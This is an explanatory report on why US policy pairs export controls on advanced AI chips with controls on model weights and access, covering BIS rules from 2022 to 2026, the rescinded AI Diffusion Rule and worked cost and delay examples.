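# Why US AI Policy Pairs Export Controls on Chips with Export Controls on Models

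## What the United States controls: chips, model weights and access to models

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence for exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. Since January 2025 it has also tried, by several routes, to restrict the AI models that companies train on such chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, handles both. It writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exporting civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. The United States pairs the controls because a rival that cannot buy the chips may still obtain a finished model, and one that cannot get the model may still train its own if it has the chips. In November 2026, however, BIS widened its chip controls and, in the same document, deleted its only standing control on model weights.

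### How a model is trained and run

A large AI model is a very long list of numbers, called model weights, that determine what the model produces in response to a given input. Training sets these weights. Software feeds the model text or other data, measures how far its output is from the right answer, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times.

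Regulators measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it uses. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which put model weights under export control for the first time, set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, according to a legal summary on Mondaq. A chip performing 10¹⁵ operations every second would need more than 3,000 years to reach that threshold, while 10,000 such chips would need about four months. Developers therefore buy thousands of chips and connect them to work as one machine.

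Running a model, which engineers call inference, doesn't change its weights. Chips use the weights and the user's input to compute the answer piece by piece. One answer takes a tiny fraction of the computation of a training run, but a popular service computes answers for millions of people at once, and the biggest models do not fit on a single chip. Kimi K3, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). At one byte per weight, they take up 2.8 terabytes, about twenty times the memory of one Nvidia H200, a widely used AI chip. A country short of chips therefore trains fewer models and can offer the ones it has to fewer people.

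BIS gives both uses as grounds for control. In Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule of November 2026, the stated worry is computing power that can "train and run" models useful for weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. (That rule has "Super Intelligence", or "SI", wherever earlier ones had "AI". The change follows an executive order and makes no difference to what BIS controls.)

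### A chip, a file and a service

Chips are physical goods, so a foreign buyer who wants ten thousand of them has to get ten thousand across a border, where customs officers can seize them. Customs officers cannot follow how a chip is used after it crosses. An owner abroad can rent out the chip's computing power to a customer on another continent without moving the chip.

Model weights are much harder to control than chips once they have been published or stolen. The 2.8 terabytes of a model like Kimi K3 would fit on one portable hard drive, and a copy is easy to make and works as well as the original. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with the 1990s, when the United States classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. The knowledge spread anyway through academic publication and open-source software, and the government had dismantled most of the restrictions by 2000.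 The comparison is fair for copying but weaker for use, because an encryption program ran on any office computer, whereas a frontier model needs a rack of AI chips to run. Developers of closed-weight models also keep the weights on their own servers, so there is very little to intercept unless someone steals them.

Most people who use a closed-weight model never have a copy of its weights. They type into an app, or their software sends a request through an application programming interface (API), and the developer's servers send back an answer. This is model access, and the developer can switch it off. In June 2026, Anthropic disabled two models for all users worldwide after the Commerce Department ordered it to obtain licences before providing them to any foreign person. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that an administrative order can now withdraw a hosted model at any time and without notice.

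Export law developed around things that move, and a service does not obviously move anything. BIS has long treated shipping hardware abroad, sending code abroad and offering code for download there as exports. It did not treat letting foreigners use software on a US server as an export, provided they could not download the software and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this position, along with a parallel one on rented computing power that BIS took in January 2009 and reaffirmed in 2014. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS reasoned that a company renting out computing power sends its customer no hardware, code or technical know-how. Hosted access therefore has the weakest basis in export law of the three,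 although it is the easiest to cut off in practice.

### How the export rules work

BIS gets its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its rules apply to anything "subject to the EAR", which includes goods of US origin, goods shipped from the United States, foreign goods that contain more than a small share of US content, and foreign goods that derive from US technology in ways described below. The rules still apply after an item's first sale. A "reexport" is a shipment from one foreign country to another, and a "transfer (in-country)" is a change of user or use within one foreign country. Both can need a licence too.

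Whether an item needs a licence depends first on what it is. BIS gives each controlled item an export control classification number, in which the first digit is the product category (3 for electronics, 4 for computers) and the letter is the type of item (A for hardware, E for technology). The most capable AI chips fall under 3A090, and the computers and servers that contain them fall under 4A090. A ".z" at the end of some other numbers marks other products that contain such chips. Model weights had the number 4E091. BIS decides which chips belong in 3A090 using a measure called total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip does per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it is working on. If the imaginary chip above did its 10¹⁵ operations on 16-bit numbers, its TPP would be 16,000.

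Whether an export needs a licence also depends on its destination and recipient. Before the November 2026 rule, advanced AI chips needed a licence for about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). They also needed one for any destination if the recipient, or its ultimate parent company, had its headquarters in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the EAR's list of arms-embargoed countries. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) names all 24, including China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Venezuela. Hong Kong counts as part of China, and the chip rules add Macau separately.

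Under the headquarters test, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia or Germany needs the same permission as its parent in Shenzhen. In 2025 and 2026, exporters were unsure whether the test still applied, because the AI Diffusion Rule had moved it to a different part of the regulations and BIS was no longer enforcing that rule. Holland & Knight (2026) reported that BIS issued guidance on 31 May 2026 confirming that the requirement still applied.

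When the EAR requires a licence, an exporter must apply to BIS before shipping, and the rules set out in advance how BIS will treat the application. Under a presumption of approval, BIS grants the licence unless it finds a reason not to, and under a presumption of denial, it refuses unless the applicant can show why it should not. Case-by-case review falls between the two. Katten notes that direct sales of advanced chips to D:5 countries, or to companies headquartered there, face a presumption of denial, apart from a limited case-by-case path for lower-performance chips bound for China or Macau. "Lower-performance" is a relative term, because the path covers Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, as BIS announced in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). Licence exceptions let an exporter who meets certain conditions ship without applying.

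The EAR treats showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's home country, called a "deemed export". Chipmakers have dealt with this rule for decades. It is a serious concern for AI developers because many of their researchers are foreign nationals who work with model weights every day. The AI Diffusion Rule therefore exempted permanent employees of companies based in certain closely allied countries, according to Mondaq.

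Factories in Taiwan make most leading AI chips, including those that American companies design. The foreign direct product rule extends the EAR to such goods even if they have never entered the United States. An item made wholly abroad, with no US content, falls under US control if it is the direct product of US technology or software, or of equipment based on them. *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*, a law-firm article on Mondaq, presents this reach as surprising and explains it step by step. The version for advanced chips applies worldwide, and BIS kept it in November 2026. A foreign-made chip under that rule stays under US control even after someone builds it into a foreign-made server, according to the National Law Review (2026).

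Two further tools let BIS target particular companies. The Entity List names foreign organisations to which exports need a licence, whatever country they are in. Where licence applications face a presumption of denial, a listing amounts in most cases to an export ban, as Wiley Rein's *Commerce Expands EAR End-User Controls With New "50 Percent Rule"* (2025) explains. An "is-informed" letter tells a single exporter that it now needs a licence for certain items or recipients. BIS can act in a day because it doesn't have to publish a rule or invite public comment, but this also makes the letters hard to predict. BIS sent Anthropic such a letter in June 2026.

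### The chip rules of October 2022 and October 2023

BIS released its first big package of export controls on 7 October 2022. It restricted both the chips China could buy and the chips China could make, since restricting only purchases would have left the market to Chinese factories. Mondaq's *Expanded Export Controls On Doing Business With China* sorts the measures into four groups. BIS created new classification numbers so that exporting advanced chips to China required a licence. It required a licence for anything subject to the EAR that was destined for a supercomputer in China or for certain Chinese chip plants. It barred US citizens and companies from supporting such plants without a licence, even where the goods involved were outside the EAR. It also wrote two new foreign direct product rules and expanded an existing one to reach suppliers outside the United States.

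Under the 2022 test, a chip was controlled only if it exceeded limits on both processing power and interconnect speed, the rate at which it exchanges data with neighbouring chips. A designer could therefore slow the links, keep the arithmetic fast, and sell the chip to China without a licence. On 17 October 2023 BIS replaced interconnect speed with performance density, which is processing power relative to the area of the chip. Slowing a chip's links or splitting it into several smaller chips does not lower its performance density. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes the other changes. Sellers of some chips just below the new limits had to notify BIS before exporting them. BIS extended the licence requirement to 43 countries to catch shipments routed through third countries. It also tightened the controls on chipmaking equipment, apparently to match Japanese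 and Dutch restrictions, and added 13 organisations that work on AI and chips to the Entity List.

The pattern of those two years has continued. BIS restricts a piece of hardware, companies find a way around the restriction, and BIS revises it.

### The rules in December 2026

The United States now has no standing export rule on model weights. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule and would later rescind it, while the older chip controls stayed in force (Mondaq, *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*). It formally rescinded the rule on 19 November 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) both report that BIS removed 4E091, the classification for model weights, which it did not replace. *Controls In The Cloud* adds that BIS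 also removed the accompanying foreign direct product rule, and that the new licence requirements all concern advanced chips, the machines that contain them, and the software and technology associated with that hardware.

There is no longer a general duty to seek permission before exporting the weights of an advanced model, but some legal controls remain. A US developer that sent an unpublished weights file to a company on the Entity List would probably still need a licence, because that restriction depends on the recipient, not the type of item. BIS can also send another is-informed letter at any time.

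The main steps so far:

- 7 October 2022: BIS restricts exports to China of advanced AI chips and of the means to make them.
- 17 October 2023: BIS changes the technical test for controlled chips and extends licensing to 43 countries.
- 13 January 2025: BIS releases the AI Diffusion Rule, which covers chips worldwide and, for the first time, closed model weights.
- May 2025: BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
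- 13 January 2026: BIS opens case-by-case review for sales of the H200 and similar chips to China, subject to security conditions.
- 12 June 2026: BIS informs Anthropic by letter that it needs a licence to provide its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person.
- 19 November 2026: BIS extends chip licensing to data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies from D:5 countries or Macau, and rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.

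## The argument that each control makes the other more effective

A country that wants an advanced AI model has three main ways to get one. It can train its own, which takes a great many chips. It can obtain the finished weights of someone else's model, by stealing them or, if the developer has published them, by downloading them. Or it can distil a stronger model by training its own on that model's answers, which costs less than starting from nothing. The case for controlling both chips and models rests on two claims. The first is that these routes are substitutes, so if a government blocks the cheapest, its rival will turn to the next cheapest. The second is that weights are useless without chips to run them, so chip controls reduce what a rival can do even with a model it has stolen.

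### Early versions of the argument

Governments began with chips because chips are easier to find and count than anything else that goes into AI. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual reasons: a training run takes place in a building that draws a lot of power, a government can deny people the chips, and the number of operations used in training roughly indicates what the model can do. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes treating advanced AI chips as governments treat enriched uranium. That comparison no longer holds once a model exists, because every bomb needs its own uranium, while a developer trains a model only once and anyone with a copy of the file then has the model.

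Researchers pointed to this gap within weeks of the first chip rules. *Self-Destructing Models* (2022) argued that the October 2022 controls might hold back the initial training of large models but would not necessarily stop anyone from running or adapting a model whose weights were already available. One remedy it mentioned was to give people access to a model only by agreement. A 2024 report on protecting model weights by RAND, a US research institute, called them the "crown jewels" of an AI company because they embody the company's spending on data, algorithms and computing power. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) quotes Nevo and colleagues at RAND as saying that in some cases, though not all, a thief could use the full model for a tiny fraction of what it cost to train.

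The clearest early proposal to pair the controls is in *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), which Paul Scharre wrote for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The report estimates that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of ability every 8.4 months. It also estimates that by 2027 a country restricted to older chips would pay about ten times as much as its competitors to train a leading model, assuming perfect enforcement. At that rate, about 28 months of algorithmic progress would cancel the tenfold cost disadvantage, which fits the report's conclusion that such a country would be only two to three years behind. Chip controls would slow the spread of AI capabilities without stopping it, and the report argues that they would be more effective alongside rules on models, such as export controls on models trained with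 more than a set amount of computing power.

Scharre expects this for a different reason from the one that later became standard. The report suggests that controls on trained models could slow the spread of better algorithms. If they doubled the halving time to 16.8 months, the tenfold disadvantage would last about 56 months instead of 28. That would be a real gain, but it is doubtful that the controls would slow the spread of algorithms, because a rule on weights covers a file, and algorithmic ideas also spread through papers, conversations and staff who change jobs. Lennart Heim of RAND made this point in a ChinaTalk interview, *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*. He said that the leading US companies had largely stopped publishing their methods, but that a visitor could still pick up valuable techniques at the right parties in San Francisco.

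Heim also made the more familiar argument that models need protection because anyone who gets the weights needs far fewer chips or can skip training altogether. By 2026 the idea had spread well beyond chip specialists. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) predicts that "any single point of control will be circumvented" and recommends three layers: limits on the computing power available for training, limits on how people use hosted models, and identity checks on customers who access advanced systems through the cloud.

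### What it means for controls to be complements

People often call two controls complementary when each covers something the other misses. The pairing argument needs a stricter meaning, which comes from economics. Two controls are complements if together they raise the rival's cost by more than the sum of what each does alone. If C is the cost of the rival's cheapest route, the condition is:

C(both) − C(neither) > [C(chips only) − C(neither)] + [C(models only) − C(neither)]

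Rearranged, the inequality means that chip controls raise the rival's cost more when model controls are already in place than they would alone, and vice versa. If the two sides are equal, the controls are independent and a government can judge each separately. If the left side is smaller, the controls are substitutes, and having one reduces the need for the other.

Scharre's claim that chip rules work better when paired with model rules is of this strict kind. Chatham House makes the weaker argument that getting round three layers at once is significantly harder than getting round one or two. That could be true even if each layer only added its own separate difficulty.

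### A worked example

The numbers below are invented and represent the total burden on the rival, whether in money, time or the risk of getting caught. "Model controls" includes everything that makes a closed model harder to take or copy, such as export licences, better security and limits on suspicious customers, because licensing rules alone don't stop theft.

| Controls in force | Train a model | Obtain and run weights | Distil a model | Cheapest route | Gain over no controls |
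|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 4 | 6 | 4 | – |
| Chips only | 30 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| Models only | 10 | 20 | 12 | 10 | 6 |
| Both | 30 | 21 | 16 | 16 | 12 |

With no controls, the rival takes the weights, at a cost of 4. Chip controls alone triple the cost of training but add only 1 to the cost of running someone else's weights, so the rival still takes the weights, at a cost of 5. Model controls alone make the weights expensive and distillation harder, so the rival trains its own model, at a cost of 10. With both in force, training costs 30 and weights cost 21, so distillation is the cheapest route at 16. Together, the controls raise the rival's cost by 12, compared with 7 if their separate effects of 1 and 6 are added.

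The extra 5 comes entirely from the rival's freedom to choose a route. Within each route, the effects of the two controls add up. For example, obtaining and running weights costs 4 without controls. Chip controls add 1 and model controls add 16, for a total of 21. The controls become complements because model controls push the rival towards training, where chip controls add the most cost.

The argument depends on model controls being strong enough to make the rival choose a route other than taking the weights. If security is poor and model controls raise the cost of obtaining and running weights only from 4 to 8, the rival takes the weights in every case. Its cost is 5 under chip controls, 8 under model controls and 9 under both, so the joint gain of 5 is exactly the sum of the separate gains of 1 and 4. Leaving distillation uncontrolled weakens the argument less. If model controls protect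 the weights but don't affect distillation, the cheapest route costs 6 under model controls alone and 10 under both. The joint gain falls from 12 to 6, but it is still more than the separate gains of 1 and 2 combined.

An open-weight model changes the result much more. Suppose a developer anywhere publishes a model as capable as the closed ones, and the rival can run it at a cost of 3, or 4 under chip controls. The cheapest route now costs 3 without chip controls and 4 with them, whether or not there are model controls. Model controls therefore add nothing, while chip controls still add 1 because they make any model more expensive to run.

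Open models may not be "equally capable". Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* acknowledged that Kimi K3, which is open, still trailed the strongest closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI. If Kimi K3 can do a task well enough, controls on closed models gain the United States nothing for that task. If only the leading closed models can do it, the original table still applies. A model control can also encourage open releases. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* noted that the AI Diffusion Rule exempted published weights, which gave other countries a reason to favour open-source development.

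The table also assumes fixed costs, although a rival that expects the controls to last will invest in getting round them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that some critics thought the United States had imposed chip controls too early and should have kept China dependent on foreign suppliers, while others replied that China was working towards independence long before October 2022. CEPA, a Washington think tank, describes a similar argument that Chinese firms which build on Western open models have less reason to develop their own. In the example, if the rival's own chip industry brought the cost of training under chip controls down from 30 to 11, both controls together would gain 7, exactly the sum of their separate gains, so pairing them would no longer have an advantage.

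### The same argument in terms of delay

Governments usually hope that export controls will gain them time. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models an actor that can gain a capability through several routes at once, including independent development, theft, distillation and rival releases. Each route has a constant chance of succeeding in each period, and the actor gains the capability as soon as one succeeds. The average wait is therefore one divided by the sum of the routes' success rates.

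If two routes each have a rate of 0.5 a year, again with invented numbers, the average wait is one year. A control that cuts one route's rate to 0.1 lengthens the wait to 1 ÷ 0.6 years, or 20 months, a delay of eight months. Cutting both rates to 0.1 lengthens it to 1 ÷ 0.2, or five years. That is a delay of four years, compared with 16 months for the two separate delays added together. In this model, controls on separate routes are always complements, because each further cut of the same size to the total rate lengthens the wait by more than the one before. The effect can still be very small. With a third, uncontrolled route at a rate of 2 a year, such as frequent open-weight releases, the average wait is four months with no controls and about five and a half months with both.

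These results assume that the routes are independent, which isn't entirely true, because a rival short of chips will be slower at both training and distillation. Restricting a model also delays the people who would use it for defence, such as those who maintain software and look for its flaws. This cost, which the table above leaves out, is the main subject of Commey. The paper's baseline assumes that well-resourced adversaries take about 1.05 years on average to find an adequate substitute for a restricted model and that ordinary defenders take about 1.43. If that is right, the restriction gives the adversaries a head start. It may still be worthwhile, because it also keeps the model from opportunistic criminals who have no other way to get anything comparable.

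### What it takes to run a stolen model

Kimi K3 provides a test of the claim that weights are of limited use without chips, because its weights are public and people have measured what it takes to run them. At one byte per weight, the model would fill the memory of about 20 H200s, which hold 141 gigabytes each. It actually needs fewer because Moonshot released most of the weights in a compressed form that takes about half a byte per weight.

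One user reported on Moonshot AI's download page for the model that the compressed version, running on 16 H200s in two machines, took 13 minutes to start. It then produced about 147 tokens (words or parts of words) a second across 54 simultaneous requests, and total output was still rising as the user added more requests. On newer hardware, the model barely fits on one machine with eight B300 chips and needs at least 16 of the slightly older B200s, according to *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) by the team behind vLLM, an open-source program for running models. Nvidia publishes instructions for a larger installation that uses 32 H200s.

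Chip controls can't realistically prevent a government from running one copy of a model it has stolen. Any state and many companies could get the chips needed to do that. Smugglers could bring them in with a single shipment, and since January 2026 BIS has been willing to consider sales of the H200 to China case by case.

Running it for a whole country would take far more chips. If a million people each used 10,000 tokens a day, they would use about 116,000 tokens a second on average. At the rate in the user's report, this would take nearly 800 copies of the model on about 12,600 chips, and ten million people would need 126,000 chips. A well-run service would probably need fewer. The user's setup was a first attempt on older chips, and vLLM reached 370 tokens a second for a single user on 16 of Nvidia's newer GB300s, compared with 17 on the H200s. But even if a professional team got ten times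 as much from each chip, it would still need about 12,600 chips for ten million users, and more at busy times of day.

Heim drew the same contrast in the interview with ChinaTalk, saying that a country short of chips might serve one million users instead of ten million. Fewer users bring in less revenue and data, which leaves less of both for developing the next model. Heim also thought that the restrictions on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory attached to AI chips, limited running models more than training them, because running them usually takes more memory relative to the calculation involved.

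The need for both weights and chips complicates the pairing argument, because the rival must wait for whichever arrives last. Training, theft and distillation, by contrast, are alternatives, so it waits only for the quickest of them. Suppose that the rival could get weights and chips in two months each, and that a control on either would raise its wait to 20 months. The rival would then be delayed until month 20 whether one control was in place or both. On this reasoning alone the controls are substitutes, and if chip controls really made stolen weights useless, the United States would have less reason to protect the weights. The second control would still provide insurance in case the first failed. If each control fails half the time, and for unrelated reasons, both fail only a quarter of the time.

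### Harms that need one copy and harms that need thousands

How much protection chip controls give after a model is stolen depends on the thief's motive. Banerjee's short blog post *Why Steal Model Weights?* lists the possible motives. Selling access to the stolen model is one of the least promising, because a state such as Russia lacks the chips to compete with OpenAI on price. A more worrying motive is misuse, where the thief retrains the model to remove its safeguards and then uses it for weapons development, bioterrorism or mass surveillance.

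These uses need very different amounts of computing power. Surveillance needs more as the number of people watched grows, and following a large population would take a large data centre. A small team trying to make a biological weapon needs only answers to its own questions. At the rate in the H200 report, one copy of Kimi K3 produces about 12.7 million tokens a day, enough for 2,500 answers of 5,000 tokens each. Some cyberattacks also need little computing power. Fifty-four simultaneous requests would be enough for a team of AI agents working on a single target, though a campaign against thousands of organisations would need more. Once the weights are stolen, chip controls do almost nothing to prevent harms that need so little computing power. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) adds that a thief could remove the safeguards and pass the unrestricted model on to others, each of whom would need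 only enough chips to run one copy.

Economic use mostly requires many chips. At 54 AI agents per 16 chips, running 100,000 agents at once would take about 30,000 chips. In Heim's comparison of computing power to a workforce, a country with ten times as much computing power has in effect ten times as many AI employees. Much military use also requires many chips, since armed forces would want models for logistics, planning and the analysis of huge amounts of intelligence, but some military uses need few. The American Action Forum, a US think tank, cites a Reuters report that Chinese research institutions linked to the army had used Llama, a model published by Meta, to build a tool for gathering and processing intelligence. A prototype like that needs few chips, although using it throughout an army might need thousands.

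AI research is the hardest case to classify. Banerjee thinks the best reason to steal a model is that it is unreleased and would speed up the thief's own research, perhaps enough for a lagging country to overtake the leader. *AI Security Priorities* warns that theft could erase years of technological advantage. That may be right in the short run, because the thief gets the stolen model's abilities immediately. But Banerjee also notes that the weights reveal little about how the developer trained the model, and a research programme needs chips to run both its AI researchers and the experiments they propose. A country under effective chip controls could catch up with the current generation of models by stealing one and still fall behind on the next.

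## The 2025 rule that controlled chips and model weights together

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 is the fullest attempt so far to control chips and models together. BIS released it a week before President Biden left office. The rule put both under one worldwide licensing system and made the controls on model weights depend on the controls on chips. BIS never enforced it, so it can be judged only on its design.

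### The reasons BIS gave

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), opens with four dangers, which BIS took from a US intelligence assessment of February 2024. Advanced models could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, support powerful cyberattacks, strengthen foreign armies and intelligence services, and make mass surveillance easier. BIS gave the most detail on chemical and biological weapons. A model trained on data about chemical compounds or biological sequences might give an amateur a procedure for making such a weapon and help when it went wrong.

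BIS then argued for controlling chips and model weights together. It reasoned that a hostile government that had worked out a model's architecture and supporting code would still need the weights, and could not train its own without thousands of advanced chips.

BIS planned to let each generation of models and chips spread abroad in stages, so that governments had time to learn what a new generation could do before its weights were stored all over the world. It did not want to stop exports altogether, because foreign companies would find uses for AI that American ones would miss, and US developers needed data centres abroad to serve foreign customers.

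### Chips: three groups of countries

BIS extended the licence requirement for the most advanced chips from about 40 countries to every destination, and then made exceptions for buyers it trusted.

Companies based in 18 allied or partner economies could keep buying the chips without a licence. These were Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. BIS chose them because their governments had measures against diversion and their companies were likely to use AI in ways that served shared security interests. A buyer had to certify that it would not pass the chips to companies from outside the group, or rent them to such companies for training a controlled model. BIS kept its existing presumption of denial for D:5 countries and Macau.

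All other countries, including Poland, Switzerland, India, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, fell in between. BIS set limits for these countries in total processing performance (TPP). The standard AI chip at the time was Nvidia's H100, and The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that 12 million TPP equals about 750 H100s, at 16,000 TPP each.

| Who could buy in a middle-tier country | Limit in TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
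|---|---|---|
| One buyer, without a licence, per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| All licensed buyers in the country together, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 49,000 |
| The same, if the government gave security assurances | up to 1,580 million | 99,000 |
| One authorised company, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| The same company, 2027 | 5,064 million | 317,000 |

Once licensed buyers had reached the country limit, BIS would refuse further applications. A company could avoid that limit by becoming a "validated end user", with its data centres approved by BIS in advance. Its chips then counted against its own allowance instead of the country's, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). BIS set the company allowances to keep their holders about 12 months, or one generation, behind the clusters needed for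 the most advanced models.

Companies from the United States and the 18 favoured economies could apply for a single authorisation to build data centres almost anywhere. They could place no more than 25% of their computing power outside the favoured group, and no more than 7% in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, the aim was to keep most AI data centres in the United States and allied countries.

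Authorised companies also had to meet security requirements, many of which concerned the models inside the data centre more than the chips. They had to follow the US government's standards for its own highly sensitive cloud systems and have an outside auditor confirm this every year. They had to keep server rooms windowless and prevent former employees of D:5 governments and militaries from entering unescorted. They also had to report their chips to BIS twice a year and remove Chinese-made AI chips from their supply chains.

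The operator had to keep a controlled model's weights on machines that no other organisation used, and limit how fast data could leave through each connection. If a connection was fast enough for someone to copy the weights out within six months, the operator could offer only narrow, reviewed functions through it. For a model with a trillion weights at one byte each, that threshold is about 63 kilobytes a second, much slower than an ordinary home internet connection, so the restriction would have applied to almost any useful connection.

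### Model weights: classification 4E091

The new classification, 4E091, covered the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. BIS used training operations to estimate a model's ability because researchers had found that, for a given architecture, models trained with more computing power generally perform better. It chose 10²⁶ because companies around the world already held the weights of smaller models, so restricting those would have achieved little. Government experts expected the next generation of models, trained with about 10²⁶ operations, to make the dangerous activities on BIS's list significantly easier.

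BIS would presume denial for any recipient headquartered outside the United States and the 18 favoured economies. This default was stricter than the one for chips, where the middle group could expect approval up to its limit. BIS reasoned that a single leaked copy could give a terrorist group permanent use of everything the model can do. Companies from the favoured group could receive weights without a licence, even at their sites in middle-tier countries, if the storage met the security standards. People anywhere could still use the models through apps and APIs, which the rule did not newly restrict.

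Three exclusions narrowed the control. The first covered published weights, which generally fall outside the EAR. BIS judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being, and it knew of no open model trained with 10²⁶ or more operations.

The second covered closed models weaker than the best open one, since there is little reason to steal a model worse than one available for free. BIS would count how many operations it took to match the best published model, and any closed model trained with fewer was exempt. *The Parting Blow*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, says the threshold could therefore "float upwards". Developers could classify their own models using government guidance or ask BIS to do it. ArentFox Schiff warned its clients that they might find the comparison very difficult.

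The third exclusion let companies retrain an open model and keep the result private. The extra training could use up to 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25% of the training total, whichever was higher. (The preamble gives the first figure as 2 × 10²⁵, apparently by mistake.) The two limits are equal when the total is 10²⁶ operations, and above that the 25% limit is higher.

A technical note covered distillation. If more than 10% of a model's training operations used unpublished material generated by another model, the developer had to add the operations spent generating it. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train that model too. Suppose a developer trained a small model with 10²⁵ operations, 20% of them on unpublished answers from a closed model that had taken 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train. The small model would count as having taken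 more than 2.1 × 10²⁶ operations and would need a licence. The note made it harder for law-abiding companies to move a controlled model's abilities abroad in a smaller model, but it probably would not have stopped a company that distilled in secret.

### What 10²⁶ operations amounts to

BIS included a formula for counting operations. When a model processes one piece of training data, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about twice as much, so the total is six operations per weight per piece of data. For a model with N weights and D tokens of training data:

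operations = 6 × N × D

A model with 1 trillion weights, trained on 17 trillion tokens, takes 6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³, or about 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations. It would just have crossed the threshold. (Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, and for those N is the number in use.)

An H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, roughly 40% of its theoretical maximum, because it often waits for data. In three months, or 7.9 million seconds, one chip performs about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations, so completing the whole run in that time would take roughly 32,000 H100s.

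Thirty-two thousand H100s come to 512 million TPP, which is lower than most of the limits on chips, including the 790 million for a middle-tier country and the 633 million for an authorised company in early 2025. The limits alone would not have kept a middle-tier country from training a controlled model, at least if one buyer had obtained most of the country's share, and BIS was relying on other provisions to prevent that.

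### How the rule joined its two halves

Consider an imaginary company in Warsaw that wanted to train this model. Poland was not in the favoured group.

As a validated end user, the company could have enough chips, but it would need BIS's permission to train a 4E091 model in Poland. It could try renting chips in Germany, but a German owner who had bought them under the licence exception had promised not to rent them out for this purpose. It could also set up an American subsidiary and rent chips in the United States, but BIS told cloud providers to treat such a customer as a warning sign, ask whether it planned to take the weights abroad, and make sure someone applied for a licence.

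Buying 32,000 chips under ordinary licences was the most promising route, but it would have used about 65% of Poland's three-year allocation, and BIS could have attached conditions. If the purchase had succeeded and the company had trained its model in Warsaw with Polish engineers, the model might seem to be a Polish product outside US government control.

A new foreign direct product rule made model weights produced abroad subject to US law. Older rules of this type covered a foreign chip because the factory that made it used American equipment. BIS treated the data centre as the factory and the weights as its product. Because the servers contained chips already under the EAR, the weights came under the EAR too. They remained covered wherever they went, even if someone later retrained or compressed the model on other machines.

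The Warsaw company could still keep the weights on its own servers and sell access to anyone the other export rules allowed. It could also give a copy to a German company with a secure enough data centre. It needed a licence, which BIS would presumably refuse, to give a copy to a partner in Brazil or to another Polish company. Yet it could publish the weights for anyone to download without a licence, even though the rule was meant to keep powerful models from spreading.

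Controlling chips as well gave BIS some power to enforce the control on weights. BIS had little chance of noticing a file of weights being moved between two offices in Warsaw. But if it found out, it could cancel an authorised company's status and refuse it more chips, which is a serious threat to a company that needs new ones every year.

It also meant that the US had authority over foreign models only as long as their developers used chips under US control. A company that trained on chips made without US technology had no obligations to BIS for the resulting weights. The rule therefore gave developers in the middle group another reason to look for such chips, besides the limits on how many American chips they could buy.

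### Objections and the government's answers

The chipmakers Nvidia and AMD argued that the restrictions could push countries to buy from China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, had warned days before the rule's release that BIS would put arbitrary limits on American sales and hand the market to foreign competitors. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told a Senate hearing that the message to 120 countries was that they could not count on the United States for the AI they needed.

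BIS had tried to answer such worries in the preamble. Buyers could still order up to about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, which would cover most universities and ordinary businesses. The limits ran to 2027 so that companies could plan, and the largest customers could apply for authorisation. These answers are fair for a hospital or a bank, but weaker for a government that wanted a national AI industry and now needed Washington's approval for how large it could be. The warning about China held only if Chinese factories had enough good chips to sell.

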